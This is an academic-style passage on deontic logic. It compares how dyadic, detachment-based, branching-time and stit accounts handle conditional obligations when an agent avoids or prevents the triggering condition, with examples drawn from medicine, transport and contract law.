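The dyadic form records the norm but does not settle whether Uma may leave the door shut. In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot call Hansson-Lewis obligations "contextual" and distinguish them from conditional obligations as ordinarily understood. O(B|A) concerns what is best within the context A and has no bearing on whether to enter that context.

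A model with three worlds is enough to prove this. A is false in *avoid*, A and B are both true in *respond*, and A is true but B is false in *breach*. O(B|A) depends only on the two worlds where A is true, so it is true whenever *respond* is better than *breach*, regardless of where *avoid* ranks. Below, ">" means "better than" and "=" means "as good as".

| Ranking | Best worlds | Avoiding the trigger | Example |
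|---|---|---|---|
| *avoid* > *respond* > *breach* | *avoid* | required (O¬A) | not murdering; murdering gently; murdering cruelly |
| *avoid* = *respond* > *breach* | *avoid*, *respond* | allowed (neither O¬A nor OA) | not promising; keeping a promise; breaking it |
| *respond* > *avoid* > *breach* | *respond* | forbidden (OA) | with Sam already ill: hearing Ann and helping; leaving the door shut; hearing Ann and going back to bed |

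O(B|A) is true in all three rows, but the verdict on avoiding A is different in each. O(B|A) therefore implies none of these verdicts, since any verdict it implied would hold in every row. A drafter who writes only O(B|A) leaves open whether avoiding A is permitted. A program that treats this omission as permission in effect treats every duty like a promise.

The wide-scope form, O(A→B), does no better. It is true in every row because the best worlds in each are free of breaches. It is also weaker than the dyadic duty, O(B|A). If cruel murders were better than gentle ones, O(B|A) would be false, but O(A→B) would still be true because the best world would still contain no murder.

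In Uma's case, the drafter has to decide whether avoidance is worse than helping, and also how to rank the two worst worlds, *avoid* and *breach* (an open refusal). If *avoid* ranks above *breach*, a doctor who is not going to help ought to leave the door shut. This is like the conclusion of Horton's argument about the two children, but it is not obviously right here, because if Uma opened the door and refused, Ann would at least know to look for another doctor. Ranking *breach* above *avoid* reverses this advice and leaves both O(B|A) and OA true.

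### Exceptions and added circumstances

A ranking can also forbid a trigger that nobody meant to forbid. In John Horty's example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are having asparagus, you ought to. Parent's *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026) shows why Hansson's rule turns this exception into a prohibition on asparagus. Suppose you have asparagus in one of the best worlds. You do not use your fingers there, because of the general rule. But that world is also among the best worlds with asparagus, so by the exception you do use them. This is a contradiction, so you do not have asparagus in any of the best worlds, which means that you ought not to have it.

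The same reasoning applies to the tram. If speeding is forbidden in general but permitted for a late tram, then the tram is never late in the best worlds, and it ought not to make itself late. This conclusion is right for the tram, but it follows from a semantics that treats every exception, including asparagus, as something to avoid.

Parent removes the prohibition by ranking worlds by the duties agents violate in them. One world is at least as good as another if every duty violated in the first is also violated in the second. A general duty does not count as violated where a more specific duty overrides it. A guest who eats asparagus by hand therefore violates nothing, and neither does a guest who has no asparagus and uses a fork, so the two worlds are equally good. Parent also ranks worlds by how normal they are, which keeps the general rule in force. Parent evaluates "do not eat with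 your fingers" only in the most normal worlds, where there is no asparagus.

If a code contains only O(B|A), nobody violates anything in *avoid* or *respond*, and the agent violates O(B|A) in *breach*. The method therefore ranks *avoid* and *respond* level, so avoidance is allowed. The same holds for every conditional duty unless the code has another duty about the trigger. Adding O¬A puts *avoid* on top, as with murder. Adding OA puts *respond* on top, as with Uma, but then the agent violates one duty in *avoid* and a different one in *breach*, so neither of these worlds is at least as good as the other. If late trams had a duty to speed, a tram that was deliberately delayed and then sped would rank level with a punctual one. Hansson's rule condemns both the asparagus and the deliberate delay, while Parent's ranking allows both. To treat the two cases differently, the drafter has to add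 a duty for trams to leave on time.

Parent's proposal is stricter about another way of avoiding a duty, which is to cite an added circumstance. Suppose Uma does learn that Sam is ill, but she has guests for dinner, and she argues that the rule is about doctors who know that a neighbour is ill, not about doctors who know this and have guests. Hansson's rule does not settle such cases in general, because O(B|A) does not imply O(B|A∧C). The best worlds where A and C both hold may be quite unlike the best A-worlds. On Parent's account, the duty still holds by default when C is added, provided that no more specific duty overrides it and that A, B and C can all be true together. Uma's dinner party therefore does not release her from the duty unless the code makes an exception for it.

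However, requiring A, B and C to be possible together leaves a gap. If Uma gets so drunk that she can neither treat Sam nor use a telephone, then B is impossible given C, and the duty does not carry over. Closing this gap requires a separate duty not to make the response impossible.

### Calling the duty off

*Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2025) returns to A→OB but changes the meaning of the arrow. A conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false but void, like a bet whose condition isn't met. If Alice bets Bob that John will go to the party if Mary does, and Mary stays at home, nobody wins. When A is true, A→OB has the truth value of OB, with the duties worked out for the situation in which A holds.

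They object to the dyadic operator because it treats "if … ought" as a single idiom and doesn't explain what "if" and "ought" each contribute. Their version can also handle mixed sentences that are awkward to write with O(B|A), such as "if John helps his neighbours, he will just show up, but he should tell them".

Uma's conditional duty is void that night. "Void" is more accurate than "fulfilled", the result with wide scope, or "Obedient", the label in the monitoring procedure of Slavkovik and colleagues. Recording void duties separately would also let a monitor count how often an agent's duties are called off. But the label is the same for a vaccinated neighbour and a shut door, so it only helps an investigator find cases to examine.

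The old problem with narrow scope returns when people reason from what they already accept. On this account, a group accepts a sentence if it is not false in any world they still consider possible, and a void sentence is not false. Once everybody accepts that Uma did not know, "if Uma knows that Sam is ill, she must burn his house down" is void in all of those worlds, so they accept it along with the real rule. Before that, the two rules differ because Uma knows in some of the worlds the group still considers possible.

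Wide scope does work better in this semantics. O(A→B) is true only if A→B is false in no ideal world and true in at least one, so A and B must both hold in at least one ideal world. If the ideal worlds are the best worlds in the three rankings, O(A→B) is true for promises and for Uma but void for murder, because nobody murders in an ideal world. The form can therefore distinguish triggers that an agent must avoid from other triggers, but it still cannot distinguish a promise that nobody had to make from a door that Uma should have opened.

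Égré and colleagues also hold that nobody can accept both that Jones does not go and that he ought to go. Both sentences can be true, but once it is settled that he stays at home, going is no longer an option, so they argue that there is no evidence-based sense in which he should go. Similarly, after Ann has gone home, a disciplinary board that accepts that Uma never learned of Sam's illness can no longer accept that she ought to learn of it that night. To find fault with her, the board has to judge her by what was still possible while Ann was knocking.

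## Factual or deontic detachment: choosing how a duty takes effect

To find that Uma broke a duty, a disciplinary board needs an unconditional one, such as "Uma must get Sam help". O(B|A) is only a duty given that she knows he is ill. In symbols, the two rules of detachment that lead from one to the other are:

- factual detachment: from O(B|A) and A, infer OB;
- deontic detachment: from O(B|A) and OA, infer OB.

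Deontic detachment doesn't require the trigger to be true.

Both rules are hard to give up. Parent and van der Torre (2014), in *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, quote van Eck's 1982 question of how we can take a conditional obligation seriously if it can never lead to an unconditional one. Factual detachment is the obvious answer. But in Chisholm's example, Jones has to tell his neighbours that he is coming before he goes, so a duty to tell them that began only once he had gone would come too late. Deontic detachment gives him the duty in advance, because he ought to go.

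### The clash between the rules

The same example makes the two rules collide. Here is the derivation, with A for "Jones goes" and B for "Jones tells them he is coming":

1. OA (premise)
2. O(B|A) (premise)
3. O(¬B|¬A) (premise)
4. ¬A (premise)
5. OB (from 1 and 2, by deontic detachment)
6. O¬B (from 3 and 4, by factual detachment)
7. OB ∧ O¬B (from 5 and 6)

Standard deontic logic rules out line 7. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that no consistent extension of that logic can contain both rules. Strictly, the derivation proves only that Jones's four sentences are contradictory in a logic with both rules. Since they plainly aren't contradictory, that is reason enough to give up or restrict one of the rules.

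Uma's case doesn't produce the clash because it has no counterpart to line 3. Nobody has a duty to leave Sam without help if they don't know he is ill, so the board could apply both rules to her without contradicting itself. But the board needs a logic that also works for other people, and the two rules lead to different accounts of what Uma did.

### Ideal duties and actual duties

Loewer and Belzer sort dyadic logics by whether they contain factual or deontic detachment, and find that each group is about a different kind of duty.

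Deontic detachment is valid in Lewis's logic. If A holds in all the best worlds, then the best worlds are also the best A-worlds. So if B holds in all the best A-worlds, it holds in all the best worlds, which is what OB means. Factual detachment fails, as the murder example shows. Smith murders somebody, and in the best of the worlds where he murders, he does it gently. But in the best worlds overall, he murders nobody, so a gentle murder is not obligatory.

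In this logic, OB describes an ideal world, and the actual world may be far from ideal. A true trigger gives a reason for the response, but other facts may defeat that reason, since O(B|A) and O(¬B|A∧C) can both be true. Loewer and Belzer therefore read Lewis's conditional duties as prima facie duties, which hold unless something overrides them. They object that his logic cannot express what somebody actually ought to do.

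Peter Mott, Brian Chellas and Azizah al-Hibri devised logics with factual detachment. The idea behind them, as Mott (1973) describes it in *On Chisholm's paradox*, is that what we ought to do depends on "the best world we can 'get to' from this world". In al-Hibri's system, O(B|A) is true at a world if B holds in all the best worlds achievable from it with respect to condition A. If A is already true, these include the worlds that are best without any condition, so B holds in those worlds and OB follows. Loewer and Belzer take this to be a logic of actual duties, which nothing further can defeat.

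A drafter can't simply add factual detachment to Lewis's logic. One of its theorems is O(A|A), "given A, A is obligatory", which is harmless when it only means that A holds in the best A-worlds. But with factual detachment, everything true would be obligatory. Nobody could then break a duty, because whatever they did instead would be obligatory as well. Al-Hibri's system does not have this theorem.

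Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, argue that factual detachment matters much more in practical reasoning. They test their intuitions on card games, where the payoffs settle what a player ought to do. In one game a queen and a two lie on the table, and the player chooses a card twice:

| First choice | Second choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| queen | queen | $500 |
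| queen | two | $0 |
| two | queen | $250 |
| two | two | $350 |

The player ought to choose the queen first and, having done so, to choose it again. By deontic detachment, the player ought to choose the queen in the second round. But a player who has already chosen the two would lose $100 by following this advice, and ought to choose the two again.

### One violation or two

When Uma leaves the door shut, her trigger is false, so factual detachment gives her no duty to help Sam. Deontic detachment gives her that duty only if she ought to have learned that he was ill. In that case, she broke two duties, because she neither learned of his illness nor helped him.

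A doctor who instead hears Ann out and then goes back to bed breaks only the duty to help, whichever rule the board uses, because she has learned what she ought to learn. If the board judges conduct by the number of duties broken, deontic detachment therefore makes keeping the door shut twice as bad as listening and then refusing to help.

Deontic detachment looks wrong as a general rule. Parent and van der Torre argue against it with an example from Broome, in which you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. Deontic detachment implies that you ought to eat heartily even if you don't exercise. Someone who doesn't exercise and has a light supper would then have broken two duties, although the light supper was sensible.

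Uma's case is different because Sam needs help whether or not she knows about him. This makes the second breach more plausible, but it also suggests that the trigger is badly chosen. If the drafter makes Sam's illness the trigger instead, factual detachment alone gives Uma a duty to help him, and she breaks it.

The number of breaches also depends on how finely the drafter divides the steps. Suppose Uma must answer the door. If she answers, she must listen; if she listens, she must examine the patient; and if she examines him, she must treat him. Repeated deontic detachment gives her four duties, and she breaks all of them by keeping the door shut. If the code instead contained a single duty to see to whoever knocks, she would break only one. Her conduct is the same in both cases, so a penalty that grows with the number of breaches would be harsher under the first code only because of how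 it was drafted.

If each breach carries a fine, such a penalty would also give a doctor who is determined not to help a financial reason to open the door and then refuse. A drafter may want that incentive, but should choose it deliberately rather than let it follow from the logic by accident.

### Why avoidance needs a further duty

For most purposes the choice of rule matters less than this dispute suggests. Take any code of duties, and suppose that the duties in force are those that follow from the code and the facts by the two detachment rules, together with the usual steps of combining duties and drawing out their consequences. Then the following holds:

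If A is false and OA does not follow from the rest of the code, adding O(B|A) to the code adds no violation.

To prove this, suppose that adding O(B|A) did add a duty. The derivation of that duty would have to use O(B|A) somewhere. At its first use, factual detachment would require A, which is false, and deontic detachment would require OA. But everything derived before that step follows from the rest of the code, and OA does not. So neither rule can apply, and adding O(B|A) creates no new duty to violate.

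Hansson's semantics leads to the same conclusion, because everything obligatory holds in *avoid* when it shares the top rank with *respond*.

If OA does follow from the rest of the code, the avoider violates it by keeping A false, without any detachment. The choice between factual and deontic detachment can therefore add a second violation only when the avoider has already committed one. Avoidance is a breach only if there is a duty that the trigger hold or a duty that rules out the particular means of avoiding it.

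The code need not contain OA as a separate line. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, list a pattern called "forbidden conflict", which forbids bringing about a conflict between duties. Suppose a nurse must give a patient a drug by noon, but if she has not checked the chart, she must not give it. Under this pattern, she ought to check the chart, so she can't escape giving the drug by leaving the chart unread.

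Hansson's rule yields the same duty by the same reasoning that led to the prohibition on asparagus, but here the result is welcome. A drafter can thus create a duty to make the trigger true by requiring the response unconditionally and forbidding it when the trigger is false.

### Waiting until the trigger is settled

Paul McNamara objects that, under unrestricted factual detachment, the mere fact that I am going to do something horrible and entirely avoidable would oblige me to do something only slightly less horrible. For example, if Smith is going to murder somebody tomorrow, he would already have a duty to murder gently, even though he can still stay at home.

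Patricia Greenspan responded in 1975 by delaying detachment. As DeCew (1978) sets out the rule in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, an agent acquires the duty to respond only when the agent can no longer alter the trigger. Suppose I am going to get a parking ticket next month. If I get one I must pay a fine, but my duty now may be to avoid the ticket. The duty to pay begins when it is too late to avoid the ticket and ends when it is too late to pay. Greenspan writes the conditional with wide scope and reserves deontic detachment for times when the trigger is itself obligatory.

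The restricted rule has become common under various names. Silk, in *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, mentions it as "unalterability detachment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, logicians who favour deontic detachment often accept it too, in the form

□A ∧ O(B|A) → OB,

where □A means that A is settled.

Loewer and Belzer build this idea into a system called 3-D, which has both rules. They replace worlds with histories, which are complete courses of events that branch as time passes. A is settled at a time *t* if it holds in every history that agrees with the actual one up to *t*. The ideal histories are open at the start, but people's actions may rule them out. The duty at any time *t* is to bring about one of the best histories still open, so OB is true at *t* if B holds in all of them.

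In their version of Chisholm's example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to announce the visit, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. While she can still buy the ticket, she ought to buy it and call. Once she no longer can, she ought not to call, because she doesn't call in the best remaining histories. Her opposite duties therefore hold at different times.

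For either kind of detachment, 3-D also requires that the response is still possible and that the trigger is "ethically sufficient" for it, meaning that once the trigger is settled, no other fact could change whether the response is obligatory. Loewer and Belzer illustrate this with the case of Riggs, who murdered his grandfather and then claimed the money left to him in the will. The will was valid, but this was not sufficient, because the court refused to give him the money on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing.

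The same condition could handle the tram that delays itself in order to speed. Being late because of a blocked track might be sufficient for a permission to speed, even if being late alone is not. Which facts are sufficient depends on the ranking, not on the logic. Vorobej (1986), in *Conditional Obligation and Detachment*, likewise argues that facts alone never detach a duty, and defends a rule with the further premise that the response is not prohibited.

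After Ann goes home, the only history left in the three-world model is the one where Uma doesn't know and doesn't help. In 3-D, whatever is settled is also obligatory, so Uma now ought not to know. Loewer and Belzer accept this odd result when someone is deciding what to do next, because no alternative remains. To judge what someone has done, they suggest a backdated operator that is true if B was obligatory a given number of moments earlier. The board should backdate it to when Ann was knocking. If Uma ought to have learned about Sam then, she also ought to have helped him, and she did neither.

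Timing also makes the double count more reasonable. A monitor could count a duty as broken only if it is still in force when the last chance to fulfil it passes. Arabella's duty to call lapses before the call is due, so she breaks only the duty to buy a ticket. Similarly, by supper time the person on the sofa no longer ought to eat heartily. But Uma's duty to help lasts as long as she can help, so she breaks both duties.

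### Keeping a trigger unsettled

If a duty takes effect only once its trigger is settled, an agent may have a new way to avoid the duty, by keeping the trigger unsettled. Suppose a firm that employs fifty people throughout a calendar year must set up a works council during that year. The employer can dismiss somebody on any day until 31 December, so the trigger isn't settled until the year is over. By then it is too late to set up a council during that year, so the firm can employ fifty people all year and never have the duty.

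Let *s* be the first moment when the trigger is settled and *d* the last moment when the response is possible. The duty exists only from *s* to *d*, and if *s* is later than *d* it never exists. An agent can postpone the duty by delaying *s*. For example, if the trigger is "a permanent workforce of fifty", the employer can keep renewing the fiftieth employee's probation. The agent can also shorten the duty by making *d* earlier, as Uma does if she gets too drunk to use a telephone.

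Postponement works only when the trigger depends on what happens later, because past events can no longer change. A drafter can therefore prevent postponement by dating the trigger, as in "if the firm employs fifty people on 1 March", and setting a later deadline for the council. The employer can still avoid the duty by having 49 employees on 1 March, which, as before, may be permissible.

Things other than time can settle a fact. At the cottage where there should be no dog, a dog and a warning sign can be present at the same time, so timing doesn't separate the duty to have no dog from the duty to put up a sign. DeCew concludes that time limits solve some but not all of the problems with conditional obligation. In the dissertation *Conditional Obligation*, Vorobej (1983) argues against both Greenspan's account and unrestricted factual detachment.

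José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore used a broader notion of settledness in 2002. *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2018) lists the three sources of settledness that Carmo and Jones recognise. The first is time, as when the due date of a library book has passed. The second is causal necessity, as when the victim of a killing is dead. The third is practical impossibility, as when a dog owner stubbornly refuses to remove the dog and nobody dares to try to persuade her.

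Carmo and Jones also distinguish ideal from actual duties. Ideal duties depend on what was potentially possible, and actual duties on what is still possible in practice. If the dog is there to stay, there is an actual duty to put up a sign, but there is still an ideal duty to have no dog.

An avoider could exploit practical impossibility. If Uma's determination to keep the door shut settles that she won't learn about Sam, her actual duty to learn ends as soon as she makes up her mind. Her ideal duty survives, because she could have answered the door. A monitor should therefore look for violations of ideal duties. If the owner stubbornly refuses to remove her dog, the neighbours can reasonably acquire a duty to put up a sign, but her refusal shouldn't release her from her duty to remove the dog.

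### Duties for guidance and duties for blame

Straßer (2009), in *A Deontic Logic Framework Allowing for Factual Detachment*, makes a similar division without relying on time. Instrumental obligations guide an agent who takes past violations as given. Proper obligations are those that still bind an agent who has violated them, and for which others may hold the agent guilty. Different conditional duties detach in each sense:

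| Conditional duty whose trigger is true | Instrumental | Proper |
|---|---|---|
| violated, such as not killing | no | yes |
| suspended by an exception, such as not eating asparagus by hand | no | no |
| contrary-to-duty and in conflict with the violated duty, such as killing gently | yes | no |
| contrary-to-duty without such a conflict, such as apologising for a broken promise | yes | yes |

Straßer implements this in an adaptive logic, which lets duties detach by default and withdraws them when the premises reveal a violation or an exception.

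If Uma ought to have learned about Sam, she has violated that duty, so it remains a proper obligation but not an instrumental one. Her duty to help him does not detach in either sense, because its trigger is false. A planning program needs the list of instrumental obligations to decide what to do next, but an auditor who used that list would find no violation by Uma.

Under Straßer's definition of an exception, a circumstance excuses an agent from a duty only if the code permits both the circumstance and the conduct. The code permits asparagus, so eating it by hand is an exception. If trams have a duty to leave on time, the code doesn't permit the tram to be late, so its speeding is a violation even though late trams may speed. But Straßer also treats a duty as excepted when an agent unavoidably fails to meet it, as when a blocked track holds up the tram. The logic can therefore distinguish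 an innocent delay from a deliberate one, provided that the code contains the duty to leave on time and the monitor can identify which delays were avoidable.

Beirlaen and Straßer take a less strict view of old violations. They treat each derivation of a duty as an argument, which can use either kind of detachment. Settled facts attack arguments for duties that nobody can fulfil any more, along with every argument that builds on those arguments. At the cottage, factual detachment gives a duty to put up a sign because there is a dog, while deontic detachment gives a duty not to put one up because there ought not to be a dog. Once the dog's presence is settled, it defeats the duty to have no dog and everything derived from that duty, so only the duty to put up the sign remains.

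This is good advice for the owner of the cottage, but it removes any trace of the duties an avoider had. If a code requires Uma to learn about Sam, then while Ann is knocking, Uma has a duty to learn and, by deontic detachment, a duty to help. After Ann leaves, it is settled that Uma didn't learn, and this defeats both duties. A board that ran the program the next morning would find neither in force. A monitor using such a system should therefore save the list of duties at each step and not recompute it afterwards.

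### Keeping the trigger with the response

Parent and van der Torre's 2014 proposal is to change what deontic detachment yields:

aggregative deontic detachment: from O(B|A) and OA, infer O(A∧B).

If you ought to exercise and eat heartily, it doesn't follow that you ought to eat heartily. To block this inference, Parent and van der Torre give up the principle that whatever an obligatory thing entails is also obligatory, because it would let O(A∧B) directly imply OB. Their system belongs to input/output logic, in which norms are rules that have no truth values and take facts as input and give duties as output.

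The conjunction remains in force after a violation. They discuss a man who ought to attend a meeting on 5 August and who ought to send a note on 2 August if and only if he is going to be absent. On 2 August he could still attend but doesn't intend to. He ought to change his mind, send no note and attend. Telling him only to send no note would be bad advice, since he might follow it and still stay at home.

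For Uma, the output contains a duty to learn and a duty to both learn and help. Both are in force and she fulfils neither, so a program that counts false formulas will report two violations. But failing to learn is enough to make the conjunction false, so it is better to count the norms she has broken. She broke only one, the norm that she should learn, since the norm "if she knows, she must help" was never triggered. The output keeps violated duties, so the board will still find this breach in the morning.

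Without the entailment principle, Uma's duty to treat Sam and phone his daughter no longer implies that she ought to treat Sam. If the parts matter separately, the drafter has to write them as separate duties.

### Choosing a rule for each norm

A drafter can choose between factual and deontic detachment for each norm in a code. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) let each norm have either a factual condition, which has to follow from the facts, or a deontic condition, which has to follow from duties already derived. A norm is triggered when its condition is proved, but it also has constraints that can block it. For example, people ought to return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

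Suppose that Jones's duty to tell his neighbours has a deontic condition, that his duty not to tell them has a factual one, and that each norm applies only if its conclusion is consistent with his other duties. There are then two consistent sets of duties. In one, he ought to go and tell them, and in the other, he ought to go but ought not to tell them. The logic accepts a duty if it belongs to at least one set, so it accepts both the duty to tell and the duty not to tell, although no set contains both. The drafter or the agent still has to choose between the sets.

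With a factual condition, Uma's norm doesn't apply if she doesn't learn about Sam. With a deontic condition, it applies whenever she ought to learn about him, but a doctor who had no duty to find out and happened to know could ignore him. A drafter who wants to cover both doctors needs either both versions of the norm or a factual condition and a separate duty to learn. The second option is simpler and avoids the double count.

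The system also derives facts by default, which helps against people who avoid triggers if the trigger is Sam's illness and not Uma's knowledge of it. A default rule might be "if a neighbour's daughter comes running to the doctor's door at night, somebody in the family is ill, unless there is evidence otherwise". The program could then derive that Sam is ill without confirmation, and Uma would gain nothing by leaving the door shut. If the trigger is "Uma knows that Sam is ill", the rule makes no difference, because her guess isn't knowledge.

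The table below covers an agent who keeps A false and does not do B. "With OA" means that the rest of the code implies that the trigger, A, ought to hold, and "without OA" means that it does not. The agent breaks no other duty in the code.

| System | No violation | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual detachment | without OA | with OA | never |
| Deontic detachment | without OA | never | with OA |
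| 3-D, judged by the duties in force before avoidance succeeded | without OA | with OA, if the duty to respond lapses before it is due | with OA, if the duty to respond outlasts the trigger or ends with it |
| 3-D, judged by the duties in force afterwards | always | never | never |
| Ideal duties, detached from settled triggers | without OA | with OA | never |
| Proper obligations | without OA | with OA | never |
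| Instrumental obligations | always | never | never |
| Argumentation, while the trigger is still open | without OA | never | with OA |
| Argumentation, once the trigger is settled as false | always | never | never |
| Aggregative deontic detachment, counting norms | without OA | with OA | never |
| Default deontic logic, factual condition | without OA | with OA | never |
| Default deontic logic, deontic condition | without OA | never | with OA |

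## Making prevention of the trigger a breach

A doctor may fail to hear about an ill neighbour because nobody rings, or because she has unplugged the phone. O(B|A) treats the two cases alike, since A, that she hears about the neighbour, is false in both. A duty that A be true, OA, doesn't distinguish them either, because the doctor would breach it even if nobody rang. To make only the unplugging a breach, a code must be able to express that an agent made A false, which stit logic (from "sees to it that") was built to do.

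### What a choice guarantees

Nuel Belnap worked out the original semantics of stit, and John Horty and Franz von Kutschera independently devised the variant used here. Bartha (1993) applies it to conditional duties in *Conditional obligation, deontic paradoxes, and the logic of agency*.

As in Loewer and Belzer's system, histories branch over time. The choices available to an agent at a moment divide the histories through that moment into groups. The agent's choice determines which group the actual history belongs to, but other people and chance determine which history in that group comes about.

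The deliberative stit operator, written [u: *p*] for "Uma sees to it that *p*", is true on a history at a given moment when two conditions hold:

- positive condition: *p* is true on every history in the group Uma chooses;
- negative condition: *p* is false on at least one history through that moment, so it was not already settled.

Because of the negative condition, nobody sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4.

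Suppose it is the evening of 5 January, Sam is ill, and Ann can reach Uma only by phone. Let A be "Uma learns that evening that Sam is ill".

| History | Uma | Ann | A | Uma sees to it that A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | leaves the phone plugged in | rings | true | no |
| *h*₂ | leaves the phone plugged in | does not ring | false | no |
| *h*₃ | unplugs it | rings | false | yes |
| *h*₄ | unplugs it | does not ring | false | yes |

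On *h*₂ the trigger fails, but Uma does not prevent it, because her choice left *h*₁ open and so did not guarantee that A would be false. Unplugging the phone does guarantee this, and A was not settled as false beforehand, so Uma prevents the trigger on both *h*₃ and *h*₄. The definition depends only on what the choice guaranteed, not on what would have happened otherwise. One can object to its result on *h*₄, since Ann was not going to ring anyway.

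The table also assumes that any choice of Uma's can be combined with any choice of Ann's. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) calls this independence of agents a pivotal principle of stit logic. The principle implies that Uma cannot see to it at that moment that Ann doesn't ring, and can only make the ringing useless.

Bartha defines obligation from these parts. If W means "Uma does something wrong" and □ means "it is settled that", then

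O[u: *p*] = □(¬[u: *p*] → W).

Uma ought to see to it that *p* when it is settled that she does wrong (W) unless she sees to it that *p*. W means only that she does wrong, not that anyone punishes her. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives a proof-search algorithm for closely related logics, so a drafter could use a program to check what a list of such duties implies.

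Three doctors will serve as test cases. Each must get Sam help if they learn on the evening of 5 January that he is ill.

- Vera vaccinated Sam in October, and he is well.
- Hugo left on 2 January for a mountain hut without a phone, on a holiday he booked last summer. Sam fell ill on the 5th.
- Uma unplugs her phone on the 5th, with Sam already ill, because she guesses that Ann is about to ring.

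Assume for now that the vaccine always works. Then all three saw to it that A was false, because each made a choice that ruled out learning of an illness and could have made one that didn't. But Vera prevented the need, and only Uma blocked a claim. A good construction should therefore count Uma's choice as a breach, but not Vera's, and should at most require Hugo to arrange cover.

### A ban on prevention

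The simplest remedy is a separate duty not to make the trigger false:

O[u: ¬[u: ¬A]].

This formula requires less than OA does. Uma complies on *h*₂ as well as on *h*₁, so she doesn't have to go from door to door asking after people's health. But the same formula forbids Vera to vaccinate Sam when applied to her, and forbids Hugo's holiday when applied to him.

The drafter can narrow the ban by naming the need. With N for "Sam is ill that evening", the duty becomes

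O[u: ¬[u: N ∧ ¬A]].

The agent must not see to it that Sam is ill and the doctor doesn't know. Vera doesn't do this, since her choice guarantees that N is false. Hugo doesn't either. Sam may or may not fall ill after he leaves, so leaving doesn't guarantee N. Only Uma is in breach, because N is already settled when she reaches for the plug, and pulling it out guarantees that the doctor doesn't know.

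The narrowed ban depends only on timing, though, and its formula contains nothing about plans or reasons, so an avoider can exploit it. If Uma disconnects her phone on 2 January to be rid of patients for the winter, she is in the same position as Hugo was and does not breach the ban. If Hugo's train leaves an hour after Sam falls ill, he breaches it, even though he booked in the summer and has no idea that anything is wrong.

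A ban also leaves Sam without a doctor if Uma unplugs the phone anyway. She does wrong by unplugging it, but the condition that triggers her duty to help is still false, so she may accept the penalty and go to bed.

Swiss law has a similar ban that protects the response rather than the trigger. Until the condition occurs, a person who owes something conditionally must refrain from any act that "might prevent" due performance, under Article 152 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911), as published by droit-bilingue.ch. A drafter could use such a rule against a doctor who gets too drunk to treat anyone, but it would not cover a sober doctor who has unplugged the phone.

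### A widened trigger

To give Sam a claim to help, the drafter can widen the trigger to "A, or the agent has prevented A". If P means "at some earlier moment", this is

O[u: (A ∨ P[u: ¬A]) → [u: B]].

Once Uma has unplugged the phone, nothing she does can undo the fact that she did. Bartha proves this for stit sentences about the past in general, so if an agent has seen to something, it is settled that the agent has. The widened trigger is therefore settled too, and Uma has an unconditional duty to get Sam help while there is still time to go next door.

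Vera has also prevented A, so on 5 January she owes Sam treatment for an illness he doesn't have. Hugo owes Sam help that he cannot give from a mountain. Bartha calls Hugo's situation a "no-good-choice moment", in which every option involves wrongdoing, so everything is both obligatory and forbidden, and nothing is permitted. Even Uma's duty becomes pointless if she lets the night pass and Sam has recovered or died by the time she visits him.

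So the widened trigger needs a substitute response. Let D be "the agent has prevented A", G "the agent can still give help that does Sam good", and C "the agent compensates Sam for what the prevention cost him". Two duties then replace the one:

- O[u: (A ∨ (D ∧ G)) → [u: B]]
- O[u: (D ∧ ¬G) → [u: C]]

Compensation corrects the verdict on Vera without a special exception, because the vaccination did Sam no harm and so she owes him nothing. But it doesn't correct the verdict on Hugo, because if Sam suffered for lack of a doctor, Hugo has to compensate him for going on holiday. That is fair only if Hugo was at fault in some way. A widened trigger therefore also needs a test of fault, which courts have long tried to find.

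### Prevented conditions in contract law

Section 162 of the German Civil Code is a widened trigger with such a test. If the party who would lose by a condition prevents it in bad faith, the condition "is deemed to have been satisfied" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). Because the rule requires bad faith, it does not apply to Vera and Hugo. Conversely, under the section's second paragraph, if a party brings about a condition in bad faith for its own advantage, the condition is treated as not satisfied. The tram that dawdles in order to speed would then be treated as punctual, so its speeding would count as a violation. Section 162 is current law, and Bitter (2026) teaches it in these terms to first-year students in *Vorlesung BGB AT*. But it applies to conditions in contracts and other legal transactions, so the drafter of a statute or a software specification has to write in an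 equivalent rule.

Bad faith can be defined more narrowly or more broadly. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, follows the same rule but held in 1967 that only intentional prevention counts, not negligent prevention.

American courts can reach a similar result without pretending that the event happened. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of case law, defines a condition in section 224 as an event that must occur before performance is due "unless its non-occurrence is excused", as quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach*. Section 245 excuses the non-occurrence if a party's breach "contributes materially" to it. Because the rule requires a breach, it presupposes a duty not to interfere with the condition. The rule would not apply to Vera, because she had no duty to leave Sam unvaccinated.

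The California Court of Appeal's *Jacobs v. Tenneco West, Inc* (1986) shows how this works. In May 1973 Tenneco agreed to sell farmland under two contracts, subject to approval by its board of directors. Its officers never submitted the contracts to the board, and Tenneco argued that without approval it had no duty to sell. The court had already held in an earlier appeal that Tenneco had an implied obligation to submit the contracts. It now held that the buyers didn't have to prove that the board would have approved. Instead, Tenneco had to prove that the board, acting in good faith, would have refused. An advisory jury had found that the board would have approved, and the buyers were still entitled to the land. The trial judge had found no evidence of bad faith by the officers, but the court held that this didn't matter, because under section 245 the burden shifts whether the breach is malicious,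 intentional or negligent.

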